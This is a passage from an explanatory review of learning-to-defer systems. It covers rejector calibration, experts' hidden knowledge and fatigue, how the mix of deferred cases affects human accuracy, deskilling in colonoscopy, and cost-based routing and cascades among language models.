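Cao and colleagues tested the three losses on distorted everyday images that people had labelled. The average error in the expert's estimated accuracy was 22.9 points with the original softmax loss, 11.6 with one-vs-all and 8.1 with their own loss. The improvement is large, but the radiologist's 88% and the model's 80% in the middle group of X-rays described earlier also differ by 8 points, so an error of that size could send such cases to the wrong member of the team.

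### Calibration relative to a grouping of cases

These error figures are averages over all cases that receive similar estimates. A rejector could do well by this measure and still overestimate a radiologist's accuracy on one kind of X-ray and underestimate it on another. Nalisnick and colleagues examine the consequences for human-AI teams.

A partition divides all possible cases into groups. A predictor is calibrated relative to a partition if the probability it gives each diagnosis equals the frequency of that diagnosis in the case's group. If all cases form a single group, a predictor can meet this standard by giving every woman the same 0.5% chance of cancer. If each group contains only cases with identical data, the predictor has to give the best probability that those data allow.

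Nalisnick and colleagues assume that the model and the person are both calibrated, each relative to their own partition of the cases. A radiologist may distinguish kinds of tissue that the model treats alike, and the model may distinguish textures that look the same to her. She has internal probabilities but reports only a label.

When a formula merges the expert's label with the model's output, the result can stay calibrated relative to the model's partition of cases. It is generally not calibrated relative to the expert's partition, because one label can't convey every distinction she makes. Delegation avoids this loss by passing on either the model's or the expert's prediction unchanged. Each prediction stays as well calibrated as it was before, but only across the whole group of cases that received it. If the model assigns 80% confidence to each case in a group and the rejector sends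 half of them to the expert, the model may be right on 70% or 90% of the half it keeps.

Delegation shifts the difficulty to the rejector, which has to identify the cases where the model is better and those where the expert is. Suppose a hospital has 200 X-rays, half taken with the patient standing and half with the patient in bed. The model is right on 80% of both kinds, while the radiologist is right on 95% of those taken standing and 70% of those taken in bed.

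| How the rejector groups the X-rays | Estimate of the radiologist's accuracy | Who decides | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 82.5% | Radiologist decides all | 165 |
| Standing and in bed separately | 95% and 70% | Radiologist decides the standing X-rays, model the others | 175 |

Both rejectors are perfectly calibrated for their own groupings, but the coarser one leads to ten fewer right answers. Dividing the standing X-rays further, into some that she reads with 98% accuracy and some with 92%, would not change any decisions, because she is more accurate than the model on both. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, in general, a calibrated rejector makes the best possible decisions if, and only if, none of its groups mixes cases the expert should decide with cases the model should decide.

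The rejector may need finer groups when an expert's strengths are more specialised. Nalisnick and colleagues note that a rejector that tracked an expert's knowledge closely enough might make the expert unnecessary. This seems less likely when the rejector learns only where the expert is reliable, since knowing that she reads standing X-rays well doesn't reveal what a particular X-ray shows.

The theorem also supports giving the rejector the model's output along with the original data. The rejector then doesn't have to infer where the model is confident. Madras and colleagues did this in 2018, but most later systems do not. Nalisnick and colleagues expect it to help less when the model and rejector share most of a network.

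The theorem describes what a good rejector must achieve but does not show that training will produce one. It assumes that the rejector, the model and the person are calibrated, which is hard to verify even for fairly coarse groups. For premise 1, a hospital therefore needs evidence about the rejector within the groups that differ in whether the model or the person decides better, not just a good average over all its patients.

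### What the expert knows and the record lacks

Some groups are impossible to separate because the data don't distinguish them. Nalisnick and colleagues mention a doctor who has cared for a patient for years and knows him in a way that no AI system can. She may know that he plays down his pain and stops taking his tablets when he feels better. If this isn't in his record, neither the model nor the rejector can use it.

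In theory, learning to defer depends on what a doctor knows beyond the record, because a doctor who saw only the record could never outperform a model that made the best possible use of it. Actual models fall short of that ideal, so a doctor may also help by reading the record better than the model does. As models improve, her additional knowledge becomes the main reason to consult her.

The doctor's knowledge of her patients also makes it hard to decide when to consult her. Suppose 100 patients have records that look alike to the system, and the model is right on 80% of them. The doctor is right on 95% of the patients she has known for years but only 60% of those she has never met.

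| Patients she knows | Her average accuracy | Who decides | Right answers | Right answers if she decided only for patients she knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 74% | Model decides all | 80 | 86 |
| 60 of 100 | 81% | Doctor decides all | 81 | 89 |

With 40 familiar patients, the rejector never consults her, although she would judge those patients much more accurately than the model. With 60, it always consults her, even on the 40 strangers, whom she judges less accurately than the model does. In both rows, the rejector makes the best decision its data allow. More training cases wouldn't help, because the records of familiar patients and strangers would still look alike. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes whether the expert or the model is better. The calculation is the same if something only the expert can see misleads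 her, as when a defendant's manner in court gives a judge the wrong impression.

A hospital can sometimes reduce the problem without recording everything the doctor knows. In this example, the rejector only needs information on whether she has met the patient, which the number of past appointments would provide. Much of what doctors know doesn't show up in records like this. The hospital could instead let doctors claim cases themselves, but they would have to look through the cases first, which would use up some of the time that deferral saves.

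Nalisnick and colleagues think combining the model's prediction with the person's is more natural when the person has a lot of information that the model lacks. In one experiment, they used Kerrigan and colleagues' formula to merge an image classifier's output with the answers of simulated people. When the simulated person saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, the merged prediction was best with the best-calibrated classifier. When the simulated person saw the same image as the classifier, the worst-calibrated classifier gave the highest accuracy, because the formula was counting the same evidence twice. But combination takes up the expert's time on every case. Pugnana and colleagues' selective version, learning to ask, has to select cases before receiving the expert's input.

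### Few answers from many different experts

Even without hidden information, a rejector needs enough of an expert's answers to estimate her accuracy. Suppose a dermatologist has been right on 16 of 20 photographs of one kind of lesion. Her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so the hospital can't tell whether she is better than a model that is right 75% of the time. It would need enough answers from every dermatologist on every kind of lesion, and would have to collect them for each new dermatologist who joined the staff.

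In criminal justice, even plentiful records may not show who was right. Leitão and colleagues note that learning to defer requires true outcomes to score the expert against, and that these are missing whenever a judge has detained the defendant, a problem known as selective labels. They describe a method by Gao and colleagues that learns from the observed benefits and harms of past actions instead of from true outcomes, but it still requires a human decision for every training case.

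One response to scarce data is to learn what experts have in common. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) trains a rejector on many experts to learn how a person's past answers relate to their later performance. A new expert answers a small set of cases with known outcomes (a context set), and the rejector adapts to that expert without further training. The method worked on traffic signs and skin lesions, and its advantage grew as the experts became more varied. A hospital whose radiologists are similar would therefore gain less from it than one whose staff have different specialties.

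The initial training still requires many answers from each expert. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) proposes generating most of these answers artificially to reduce the number each expert must give. One network summarises an expert's context set, and another uses the summary to predict whether she would label a new image correctly. To learn from images she never saw, the system makes a prediction for a slightly altered copy of each one. If it is at least 95% confident, it trains itself to make the same prediction for a heavily distorted copy.

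The system then fills in the missing answers. If it predicts that an expert would be right, it records the true label. Otherwise, it records a random wrong label. It uses these artificial answers to train a rejector like the one in *Learning to Defer to a Population*.

Ramgolam and colleagues tested this with ten simulated experts, five of whom were not included in the system's training. Each expert labelled about 80% of the classes perfectly and was always wrong on the rest. The results below use about 100 real labels per expert, or 86 for the traffic signs. The middle column shows a rejector that treats all experts alike, and the last column shows the better of the two main adaptive versions.

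| Images | Model alone | Same rejector for all experts | Rejector adapted to each expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 90.4% | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| Everyday objects | 76.3% | 85.8% | 89.1% |
| Traffic signs | 74.8% | 90.2% | 92.9% |

In the object and traffic sign tasks, most of the gain came from having a reasonably good expert, and adapting to each expert added about 3 points. Ramgolam and colleagues deliberately used a weak model because a strong one would have left the experts little to do.

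The results were worse with weaker experts. When each expert knew only two of the ten object classes, the adaptive versions scored 0.9 and 3.6 points below the model alone, and the rejector that treated all experts alike scored 11.8 points below. A rejector with accurate information about these experts could have avoided the loss by leaving nearly every case to the model. Premise 1 therefore failed in the situation that matters most, because a hospital relies on the rejector to protect patients from an expert's weaknesses.

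The method also needs the few original labels to be clean, meaning each expert is consistently right or consistently wrong on a given kind of image. The simulated experts met this condition, but a dermatologist who recognises melanoma in four cases out of five would not. It's therefore uncertain how well the method would work with 100 answers from a real doctor.

### Experts who change over time

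The methods so far assume that an expert's accuracy stays the same after training. Mou and colleagues cite evidence that it can change within a single morning. In a 2020 study by Alshabibi and colleagues, 197 radiologists interpreted mammograms at workshops. Specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. At those rates, false alarms per 1,000 healthy women would rise from about 173 to 283. The radiologists may have flagged more readily and gained sensitivity in return, rather than become less skilled. Either change would matter for a rejector that weighs false alarms against missed cancers.

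Drift in an expert's accuracy should affect deferral only when it changes whether the expert or the model is more accurate. If a model is right on 80% of a group of cases and the radiologist's accuracy on them falls from 95% to 85%, she should keep receiving them. If her accuracy falls from 88% to 76%, the model should take over until she recovers. A conventional rejector can't make this switch because it uses her average accuracy at all hours.

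Mou and colleagues built two rejectors for cases that arrive in sequence. One has a separate deferral output for each position in the sequence, such as the tenth case of the day. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. Its inputs are the current case and whether the expert's last checked answer was right. When the model decides a case itself, the system gets no new information about the expert, so the network reuses the last result.

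Mou and colleagues tested both on three tasks. For everyday images, the simulated experts followed the changing accuracy of three real online workers. For chest X-rays, the expert's accuracy rose and fell over the working week, in a pattern taken from a study of fatigue among trainee radiologists. For abusive tweets, they invented the patterns. The table shows accuracy for the images and tweets, and the area under the ROC curve, averaged over 14 findings, for the X-rays.

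| Task | Pattern of the simulated expert | Conventional deferral | Separate outputs | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images | Sharp decline late in the session | 90.38% | 93.83% | 93.70% |
| Everyday images | Temporary lapse | 91.51% | 93.52% | 93.66% |
| Everyday images | Early improvement, later decline | 93.93% | 94.86% | 94.84% |
| Chest X-rays | General radiology trainees | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
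| Chest X-rays | Emergency department trainees | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
| Tweets | Steady decline | 90.70% | 91.62% | 92.05% |
| Tweets | Warm-up, then fatigue | 91.14% | 92.37% | 92.48% |
| Tweets | Improvement with practice | 93.03% | 93.43% | 93.90% |

Both methods beat conventional deferral in every row, but the experts were simulated and their accuracy depended only on the time. An actual radiologist's fatigue might affect difficult X-rays more than easy ones. The X-ray results also exaggerate the likely benefit. The fatigue study measured how closely trainees' draft reports matched the final versions, so Mou and colleagues converted its pattern into accuracy. They first scaled it to the range they had found for individual radiologists, 69.5% to 88.5%. That drift was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they amplified it until accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. They describe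 the result as a stress test rather than an estimate of how radiologists perform.

Evidence from real people is limited to the image task. Mou and colleagues replayed the 200 answers that each of three online workers had given, and the recurrent network improved on conventional deferral by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. The smallest gain could be due to chance. The researchers had chosen these workers because their accuracy changed so much. Of the 2,571 people who labelled the images, only 18 became more than 10 points less accurate in the second half of their session, and half of those had failed the attention checks. Large changes in accuracy may be more common over a ten-hour hospital shift, but we can't tell from this dataset.

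Most of the improvement came from learning when experts tend to be less accurate. Without feedback on the experts' answers, the recurrent network lost at most 0.36 points on the image task. A hospital whose radiologists tire at predictable hours might get most of the benefit by adjusting its deferral rule to the time of day. Feedback helped more when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, improving results by up to 0.58 points. Mou and colleagues found that delaying the feedback by ten cases made little difference, but a clinic may wait months to learn whether a mammogram showed cancer, which is too late to help judge how tired the radiologist was when reading it.

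Relying on feedback from deferred cases can also hide an expert's improvement. If the rejector stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it gets no evidence that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check, as a 2026 method by Montreuil and colleagues does when experts and their reliability change. In medicine, this would mean sending some patients to the team member who currently seems less accurate. A hospital could avoid that by having her read the test case but using the model's decision, though this would take some of her time.

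Mou and colleagues warn that tracking an expert requires records that employers could also use to monitor individual workers, and recommend restricting these records to deferral decisions. They also want experts to be able to overrule the system, because a rejector that classifies a radiologist as tired gives more cases to a model that may itself be wrong.

Mou and colleagues treat drift as something that happens to the expert regardless of what the system does. Another 2026 method, by Zhang and colleagues, models the expert's accuracy as a function of how many cases she has already handled. Her accuracy rises as she settles in and falls as she tires. The method learns when to defer under a limit on the share of cases that the expert and the model each handle. Its rejector has to account for the chance that each case it sends her will make her less accurate on the next.

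## How receiving the deferred cases affects the expert

The comparison rule treats the expert's accuracy on a group of cases as a fixed quantity that a system can learn from old records. But a radiologist who used to read every X-ray now reads only those the system defers to her, and she may read them differently. Premise 2 of the argument for trust assumes that she reads them as she did before.

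Even a modest drop in the expert's accuracy could cancel the benefit of deferring. In the X-ray example, the team gets 915 of 1,000 right, compared with 899 for the model alone, because the radiologist is right on 88% of the 200 deferred X-rays and the model on 80%. If her accuracy on those 200 falls to 80%, the gain disappears. At 75%, the team gets 889 right, fewer than the model alone. The rejector would keep sending her the same cases because it relies on the old records.

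### Which cases reach the expert

The deferred cases can contain a different mix of diagnoses from the cases the hospital sees overall, because a model that has learned from few examples of a condition is often unsure about it. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, measured this by testing three deferral methods on chest X-rays. The task was to recognise a pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the rarer class made up 3.21% of the training images. When each method deferred about 10% of all X-rays, the method that used only the model's confidence deferred 48.3% of the rarer class, the one that compared the model's confidence with the expert's deferred 46%, and joint training deferred 38.1%.

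If 32 of every 1,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax, the 100 deferred to the radiologist include 12 to 16 of those 32. The condition is four or five times as common in her queue as in the hospital, but most of the X-rays she reads still don't show it. Deferral gives her a more even mix of X-rays with and without the condition than she would normally see.

Pesenti and colleagues produced much more lopsided queues by removing examples of one class from the training data. With galaxy images, that class rose from about half of the deferred images to about 90% under two of the methods and 67% under the third. With tweets, it rose from about half to around 90% under all three. Such a queue can arise only if the class is fairly common among the cases the model sees in use. If the model defers a tenth of all cases and one class makes up 90% of those, that class must make up at least 9% of all cases.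 A hospital could get such a queue if it bought a model trained at another hospital that rarely saw the condition.

### People who see mostly one kind of case

Pesenti and colleagues tested whether an unbalanced set of deferred cases affects the person who receives it. They asked online participants to sort galaxies into smooth ones, which fade evenly from the centre, and non-smooth ones, which have spiral arms, bars or other visible structure. The researchers recruited 300 people and kept the 226 who had not left the browser tab more than once. Each person classified 150 images that a deferral system had passed to them. Participants knew a model had left these images to a human, but the researchers did not tell them how many of each class to expect or whether their answers were right.

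| Images received | People | Right on smooth galaxies | Right on non-smooth galaxies | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half smooth, half non-smooth | 73 | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 72 | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 81 | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the others in the same row. Both groups whose images were mostly of one class did worst on that class. The images came from the same two pools in every condition, so harder images can't explain the result. Accuracy stayed level over the 150 images, which suggests that tiredness wasn't the cause and that people did not adjust to the mix as they went along.

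The lopsided sets changed which answer people gave, but there is little sign that they made people worse at telling the two classes apart. Overall accuracy fell from 75% to about 65%. If both classes count equally, though, the three groups score about 75%, 74% and 72%, and Pesenti and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups once their analysis separated the effect of the mix from its interaction with the class. In the set that was 90% smooth, people called only about 57% of the galaxies smooth, judging from the figures. A hospital would still lose accuracy, because most of the cases it deferred would belong to the class on which its expert had become less accurate.

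Psychologists have described two effects that might occur here and would cause opposite errors. In the prevalence effect, people searching for something that is present in no more than about 10% of images miss it more often than they would if it were common, and decide more quickly that nothing is there. Pesenti and colleagues cite studies that found this in newly trained airport screeners and in breast cancer screening. The effect would have made people in the galaxy task worse at recognising the rarer class, but they were better at it.

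The test-taker's effect comes from research on multiple-choice exams. Students expect the correct answers to be spread across the options, so after several Bs in a row they doubt the next B and may change a right answer to a wrong one. Someone who expects a mixture of galaxies and has just called ten of them smooth might likewise wrongly call the eleventh non-smooth. Pesenti and colleagues favour this explanation because it predicts errors on the common class.

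Pesenti and colleagues also looked at when participants switched from one answer to the other. In the lopsided sets, but not in the balanced one, a switch was less likely to be right the longer the run of identical answers before it. They describe this analysis as exploratory, and it is weaker support than it first appears, because the same pattern would arise if people judged every galaxy separately. In the mostly smooth set, an answer of "smooth" was right about 98% of the time and an answer of "non-smooth" about 20%. Long runs are more often runs of "smooth", so the answer that ends one is usually "non-smooth" and usually wrong.

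Another possible explanation is that a faint irregularity stands out more after dozens of smooth galaxies. Telling some participants the true proportions would help separate the two explanations, since it should correct a mistaken expectation but might not change what people notice.

### From galaxies to X-rays

Pesenti and colleagues chose galaxies because the task needs no expertise, which makes the study a poor guide to the size of any effect in a hospital, and perhaps to its direction. The participants had no reason to expect one class more than the other, whereas a radiologist knows that a pneumothorax is uncommon and would not be surprised by a long run of X-rays without one. Her situation is closer to that of the screeners and mammogram readers in the prevalence studies, so a queue in which 12% to 16% of X-rays show the condition, rather than 3%, might help her to miss fewer. The researchers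 also removed unclear images, galaxies seen edge-on and images on which fewer than 60% of the original annotators had agreed, but a real queue would contain many hard cases.

However, the way a system hands over its cases also affects trained professionals. When the AI abstained in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, physicians missed necessary treatments 11 percentage points more often than they had without AI. For nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training, the increase was 10 points. The study was too small to compare the groups formally, but it gives no sign that longer training protected the physicians. A hospital would therefore have to measure its own experts' accuracy on deferred cases, separately for patients with and without the condition.

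### What to tell the expert

In the wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, people did best when they saw a note that the model had deferred but not the model's answer. This was partly because of which images the model had deferred. On a test collection of about 150,000 photographs, the model deferred 1,297. It was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept but on only 57.7% of those it deferred. Bondi and colleagues chose 80 of the deferred photographs so that the model was right on exactly half.

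Without the note, seeing a correct prediction raised participants' accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while seeing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. The same photographs tended to be difficult for both people and the model. When the model was right, most participants would have agreed with it anyway, so seeing its answer could help only a few. When it was wrong, more of them were undecided or close to the right answer, and its answer could mislead them. People were also more likely to adopt the model's answer when they were unsure of their own.

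At these rates, showing the prediction helps only if the model is right on more than about 63% of the deferred cases. The model in the wildlife system fell short of this figure, which supports hiding its predictions. But in the X-ray example, the model is right on 80% of the deferred group, and the system defers only because the radiologist is even more accurate. If she responded to predictions as the wildlife participants did, seeing them would raise her accuracy by about 2 points. Radiologists may respond differently, so a hospital would have to test both showing and hiding the predictions.

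The benefit of the note may also depend on the experimental design. Each participant saw it on half of the photographs, so it could mark those as difficult. A radiologist who receives only deferred X-rays would see it on every one and might soon stop noticing it. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold across other datasets, uses and levels of expertise. When they gave the survey to two specialists who worked with the wildlife photographs, the note improved both specialists' accuracy, but the conditions interacted somewhat differently than they had for the lay participants.

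### When delegation seemed to improve performance

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) reached a much more favourable conclusion about delegation. Their 196 online participants each labelled 20 distorted photographs of everyday objects in 16 classes. A rejector trained on earlier human answers chose which photographs to delegate. Two groups received delegated photographs, but only one of them knew it. A third group received a random selection from the whole test set.

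| | Told about delegation | Not told | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |
| Satisfaction with the task (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |

The model would have been right on 60% of the delegated photographs. Hemmer and colleagues combined the first group's answers with the model's answers to the photographs it kept, and team accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the model alone. These figures imply that the system delegated about 17% of the photographs.

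This is good evidence that a rejector can find cases that suit people, which supports premise 1. It is much weaker evidence about premise 2. The third group saw different photographs, so the 17-point gap could be entirely due to the delegated photographs being easier for people. A test of premise 2 would need a group that saw the delegated photographs mixed in with the rest. The two groups that saw the same kind of photographs differed only in whether they knew about the delegation, and they performed almost identically.

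Hemmer and colleagues also argue that delegation raised people's self-efficacy, their belief that they could do the task, and that this improved their accuracy and satisfaction. Their statistical analysis is consistent with this explanation, but participants rated their self-efficacy only after they had finished, and people who have just recognised most of the objects have good reason to feel capable. Easier photographs could have raised both accuracy and self-efficacy without either causing the other.

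Hemmer and colleagues therefore disagree with Pesenti and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Hemmer and colleagues changed which photographs people received, while Pesenti and colleagues drew from the same pools of images and changed the proportions. Hemmer's participants were also unlikely to see long runs of one answer, because each saw only 20 photographs and the test set had 16 equally common classes. The wildlife experiment could not have shown the effect of a lopsided set either, because Bondi and colleagues balanced photographs with and without animals. A system could send an expert cases that suit her and still lose part of the benefit if nearly all of them had the same answer.

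The experiments conflict on whether it helps to tell experts that the model has deferred. Telling them helped in the wildlife task, made no detectable difference in Hemmer's, and was associated with more missed treatments among Jabbour's clinicians. Pesenti's participants all knew that the model had deferred, so their results can't show whether being told makes a difference.

### The strain of seeing only hard cases

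Hemmer's system gave people photographs they could handle well. A system that defers when the model is uncertain may instead leave them with cases that are hard for everyone. Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to rate each patient's difficulty on a four-point scale. For patients on whom the AI had made a potentially harmful prediction, the average rating was 1.17 with no AI, 1.20 when clinicians saw every prediction, and 1.27 when the AI withheld some. The differences are small and the researchers did not test them for significance, but they suggest that a case may feel harder because the AI has withheld its prediction.

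A whole day of such cases could be tiring in a way that an experiment with six simulated patients can't measure. Pesenti and colleagues cite work by Head and Helton that attributes lapses in sustained attention mainly to continuous mental load rather than monotony. On that view, easy X-rays give a radiologist some rest, and a deferring system takes it away. This might worsen the previously described changes in accuracy over a shift, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

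Deferral also reduces the expert's working time by less than it reduces her number of cases. Suppose that an easy X-ray takes one minute to read and a hard one takes five. Reading all 1,000 X-rays in the example, of which 700 are easy, takes 2,200 minutes. Reading only the 200 deferred ones, all of them hard, takes 1,000 minutes, so the radiologist reads 80% fewer X-rays but saves only 55% of her time. If her manager kept her daily quota at the same number of X-rays as before, her workload would more than double.

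### Loss of skill

An expert's accuracy could also decline over months because she practises less or comes to depend on the machine. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen as a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of such deskilling, by Budzyń and colleagues. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648.

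A loss of 6 points matters to patients, but the study was not randomised. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else at the centres may have changed.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

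| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it, but neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. Some loss of skill is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and those who continued had gained more than a year of experience by then, which could have hidden a loss.

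Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in timing might reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured how well they did without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A habit of waiting for the software's marks might fade once the software is gone. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was running, which would fit this explanation.

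Both studies concern AI advice rather than deferral. Under deferral, the radiologist gets no practice on the cases the model keeps but continues to read difficult ones, possibly without help. She might keep her skill with hard cases better than a doctor who always has AI advice. Trainees may be at greater risk, because they would normally learn what a healthy lung looks like from the easy X-rays that the model now decides. Neither study can show which of these effects would be larger.

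### Changing how cases reach the expert

Of the remedies, balancing the deferred set has the most direct experimental support. In the galaxy study, people were right on 75% of a balanced set and about 65% of the unbalanced ones. But the researchers knew the true class of each image, while a hospital would have to balance its queue using the model's predictions, which are least reliable for the cases it defers. The hospital would also have to give up some useful deferrals. If 14 of 100 deferred X-rays show a pneumothorax, an even split means leaving 72 of the other 86 to the model, although the rejector predicted that the radiologist would do better on them.

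Mixing in routine cases would give the radiologist some easier reading and help her keep in practice. The same cases could also be used for the blind audits described earlier. None of the experiments described here tested this approach, and it could make her more likely to miss a pneumothorax. Adding 100 randomly chosen X-rays from those the model kept would bring in only about two more with the condition. It would then appear in 16 of 200 X-rays, or 8%, which is within the range where people start to overlook rare targets.

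Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but they did not test this. A warning would take almost no effort and should work if mistaken expectations are the cause. However, a radiologist told that 86% of her queue was clear might become too ready to clear the rest.

Hiding the model's answer helped in the wildlife task but did not reduce missed treatments among Jabbour's clinicians. Hiding every prediction for a deferred patient, rather than only some, might reduce them. Jabbour and colleagues suggest formal training in what an abstention means, but nobody has yet tried this with their task.

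Letting experts pick their own cases looks less promising. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues (2019), teams outperformed the AI working alone only when the AI delegated to people. When people delegated to the AI, they tried to follow the strategy they had received but did it badly because they knew too little about their own abilities.

A hospital can record how accurate its experts are on the cases they actually receive and use those figures in the rejector in place of the older ones. This may take several rounds, because the updated rejector may defer a different mix of cases, which could change the experts' accuracy again.

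## Deferral from one machine to another

Deferral is easier to design when the expert is also a machine, because a computer program doesn't tire when it receives only the difficult cases. Typically, a small language model answers most questions and passes the rest to a larger, more expensive one. The expert can also be an exact solver, which finds the best possible solution to a mathematical problem but takes much longer than a model that estimates one.

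The comparison rule stays the same, but its inputs are much easier to obtain. A hospital may have only a few hundred of a radiologist's answers, but a developer can run the larger model on every training case. The cost of asking is a known price per call instead of a guess about the value of someone's time. If a call costs 2 cents and a wrong answer costs the user 50 cents, each call costs as much as 0.04 errors. If the larger model is right on 95% of similar questions, the small model should answer only if it is right on more than 91% of them.

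The rule is even simpler when the system defers to an exact solver. Because the solver never makes a mistake, the decision to defer depends only on how likely the small model is to be right, so Chow's rule, which uses only the small model's confidence, is the best rule.

The developer still needs verified answers to measure how often each model is right, and another model's judgments are a poor substitute. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a language model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. The old accuracy estimates may also no longer hold if the provider replaces the larger model with a new version.

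### Routers and cascades

The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) distinguishes two designs. A router picks a model before any model has answered. A cascade runs a cheap model first and moves on to a stronger one if the answer looks unreliable. The cascade has more information because it can inspect the cheap model's answer, but every model it calls adds to the cost.

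Suppose the cheap model costs 1 cent per question and the expensive one 10 cents. If 30% of questions go to the expensive model, a router costs 3.7 cents per question on average and a cascade 4 cents. If the cheap model fails so often that the cascade passes on 95% of questions, the cascade costs 10.5 cents per question, more than using the expensive model for everything. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) gives this as the reason cascades save little on complex tasks.

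According to the same paper, FrugalGPT, an early system that learned which combination of language models to use for each question, cut costs by up to 98%. AutoMix, another early system, in which the small model checks its own answer, cut them by more than half. These savings depend heavily on which models researchers compare and how much their prices differ. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) notes that most studies of two-model cascades fix the pair in advance and examine only the rule for passing questions on.

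Newer systems use more information to choose which model should answer. RouteLLM learns from records of which answers people preferred. BEST-Route chooses both a model and how many answers to request from it, then keeps the best one. It cut costs by up to 60%, while a score for answer quality fell by 0.80%. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) notes that this saving doesn't appear to include the cost of the model that picks the best answer. Another approach uses the small model's internal activity, before it writes anything, to estimate whether it will succeed. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a system of this kind matched a single model's 91.2% accuracy on mathematics problems at 17% lower cost.

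A low cost doesn't show that the system sends the right questions to the more expensive model. Suppose the cheap model is right on 700 of 1,000 questions and a checker accepts 700 of its answers. A perfect checker would accept the 700 right answers, while one that picks at random would accept about 490 right answers and 210 wrong ones at the same cost.

Many cascades score an answer by how consistently the model repeats it, but in medicine this can be a weak guide to whether the answer is correct. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, measured this consistency for 34 models on 200 radiology questions. It averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for wrong answers that could lead to serious harm. A cut-off that caught most of the dangerous answers would also send many correct ones to the next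 model.

### Deferring part of an answer

Unlike a diagnosis, a summary or a delivery route consists of many steps. Passing the whole task to the expert wastes money if the model got only a few steps wrong. Rayan and Tewari developed two ways to defer only part of an output.

In token-level deferral, the expert supplies individual steps. A token is a small unit of text, often a word or part of a word. For each token j, let r(j) be 1 if the system defers it and 0 if not. The loss is the average over all tokens of

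(1 − r(j)) × (model's loss on token j) + r(j) × (cost of asking the expert for token j)

The penalty for asking the expert can include the expert's own errors. The model uses each token the expert supplies to predict the next one. If a model is about to begin a summary with the wrong person's name, correcting that one word may prevent errors in the rest of the sentence.

Some experts can't work one step at a time. In one-time deferral, the model starts the output and the expert finishes it from a chosen position j. The loss is

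(loss on the model's part, before position j) + (cost of having the expert finish from position j)

The expert does the whole task if the chosen position is the first, and none of it if the position comes after the last token. If each word from the expert carries a penalty of 0.01, handing over an entire 20-word summary carries a penalty of 0.20.

| Expert starts at | Loss of the finished summary | Cost of the expert's words | Total |
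|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Word 8 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Word 15 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Never | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |

The best choice is to let the model write seven words and the expert the other thirteen. Mathematically, this is like choosing among several experts, one for each starting position. Offering every position didn't give the best results in Rayan and Tewari's experiments, perhaps because moving to a neighbouring position makes so little difference. They therefore let the designer restrict the choice to a few positions.

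They tested the methods on two tasks. In the travelling salesman problem, the system had to find a short route that visits 50 cities and returns to the start. A neural network began the route and Gurobi, an optimisation program, completed it. In the second task, a small language model summarised news articles with help from a larger version of the same model. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

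For each method, they plotted the loss against the number of tokens deferred and measured the area under the curve. A smaller area means the system gets more benefit from each deferred token. The table shows how much smaller each method's area was than that of a rejector that defers at random, with the standard deviation over five runs in brackets. A negative figure means the method did worse than random deferral.

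| Method | Routes | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Whole output, best method | 6.2% (2.1) | 0.4% (3.5) |
| One-time, best confidence rule | −4.4% (3.6) | −1.5% (2.1) |
| One-time, trained rejector | 11.5% (2.4) | 2.4% (4.0) |
| Token-level, best confidence rule | Not tested | 5.5% (1.0) |
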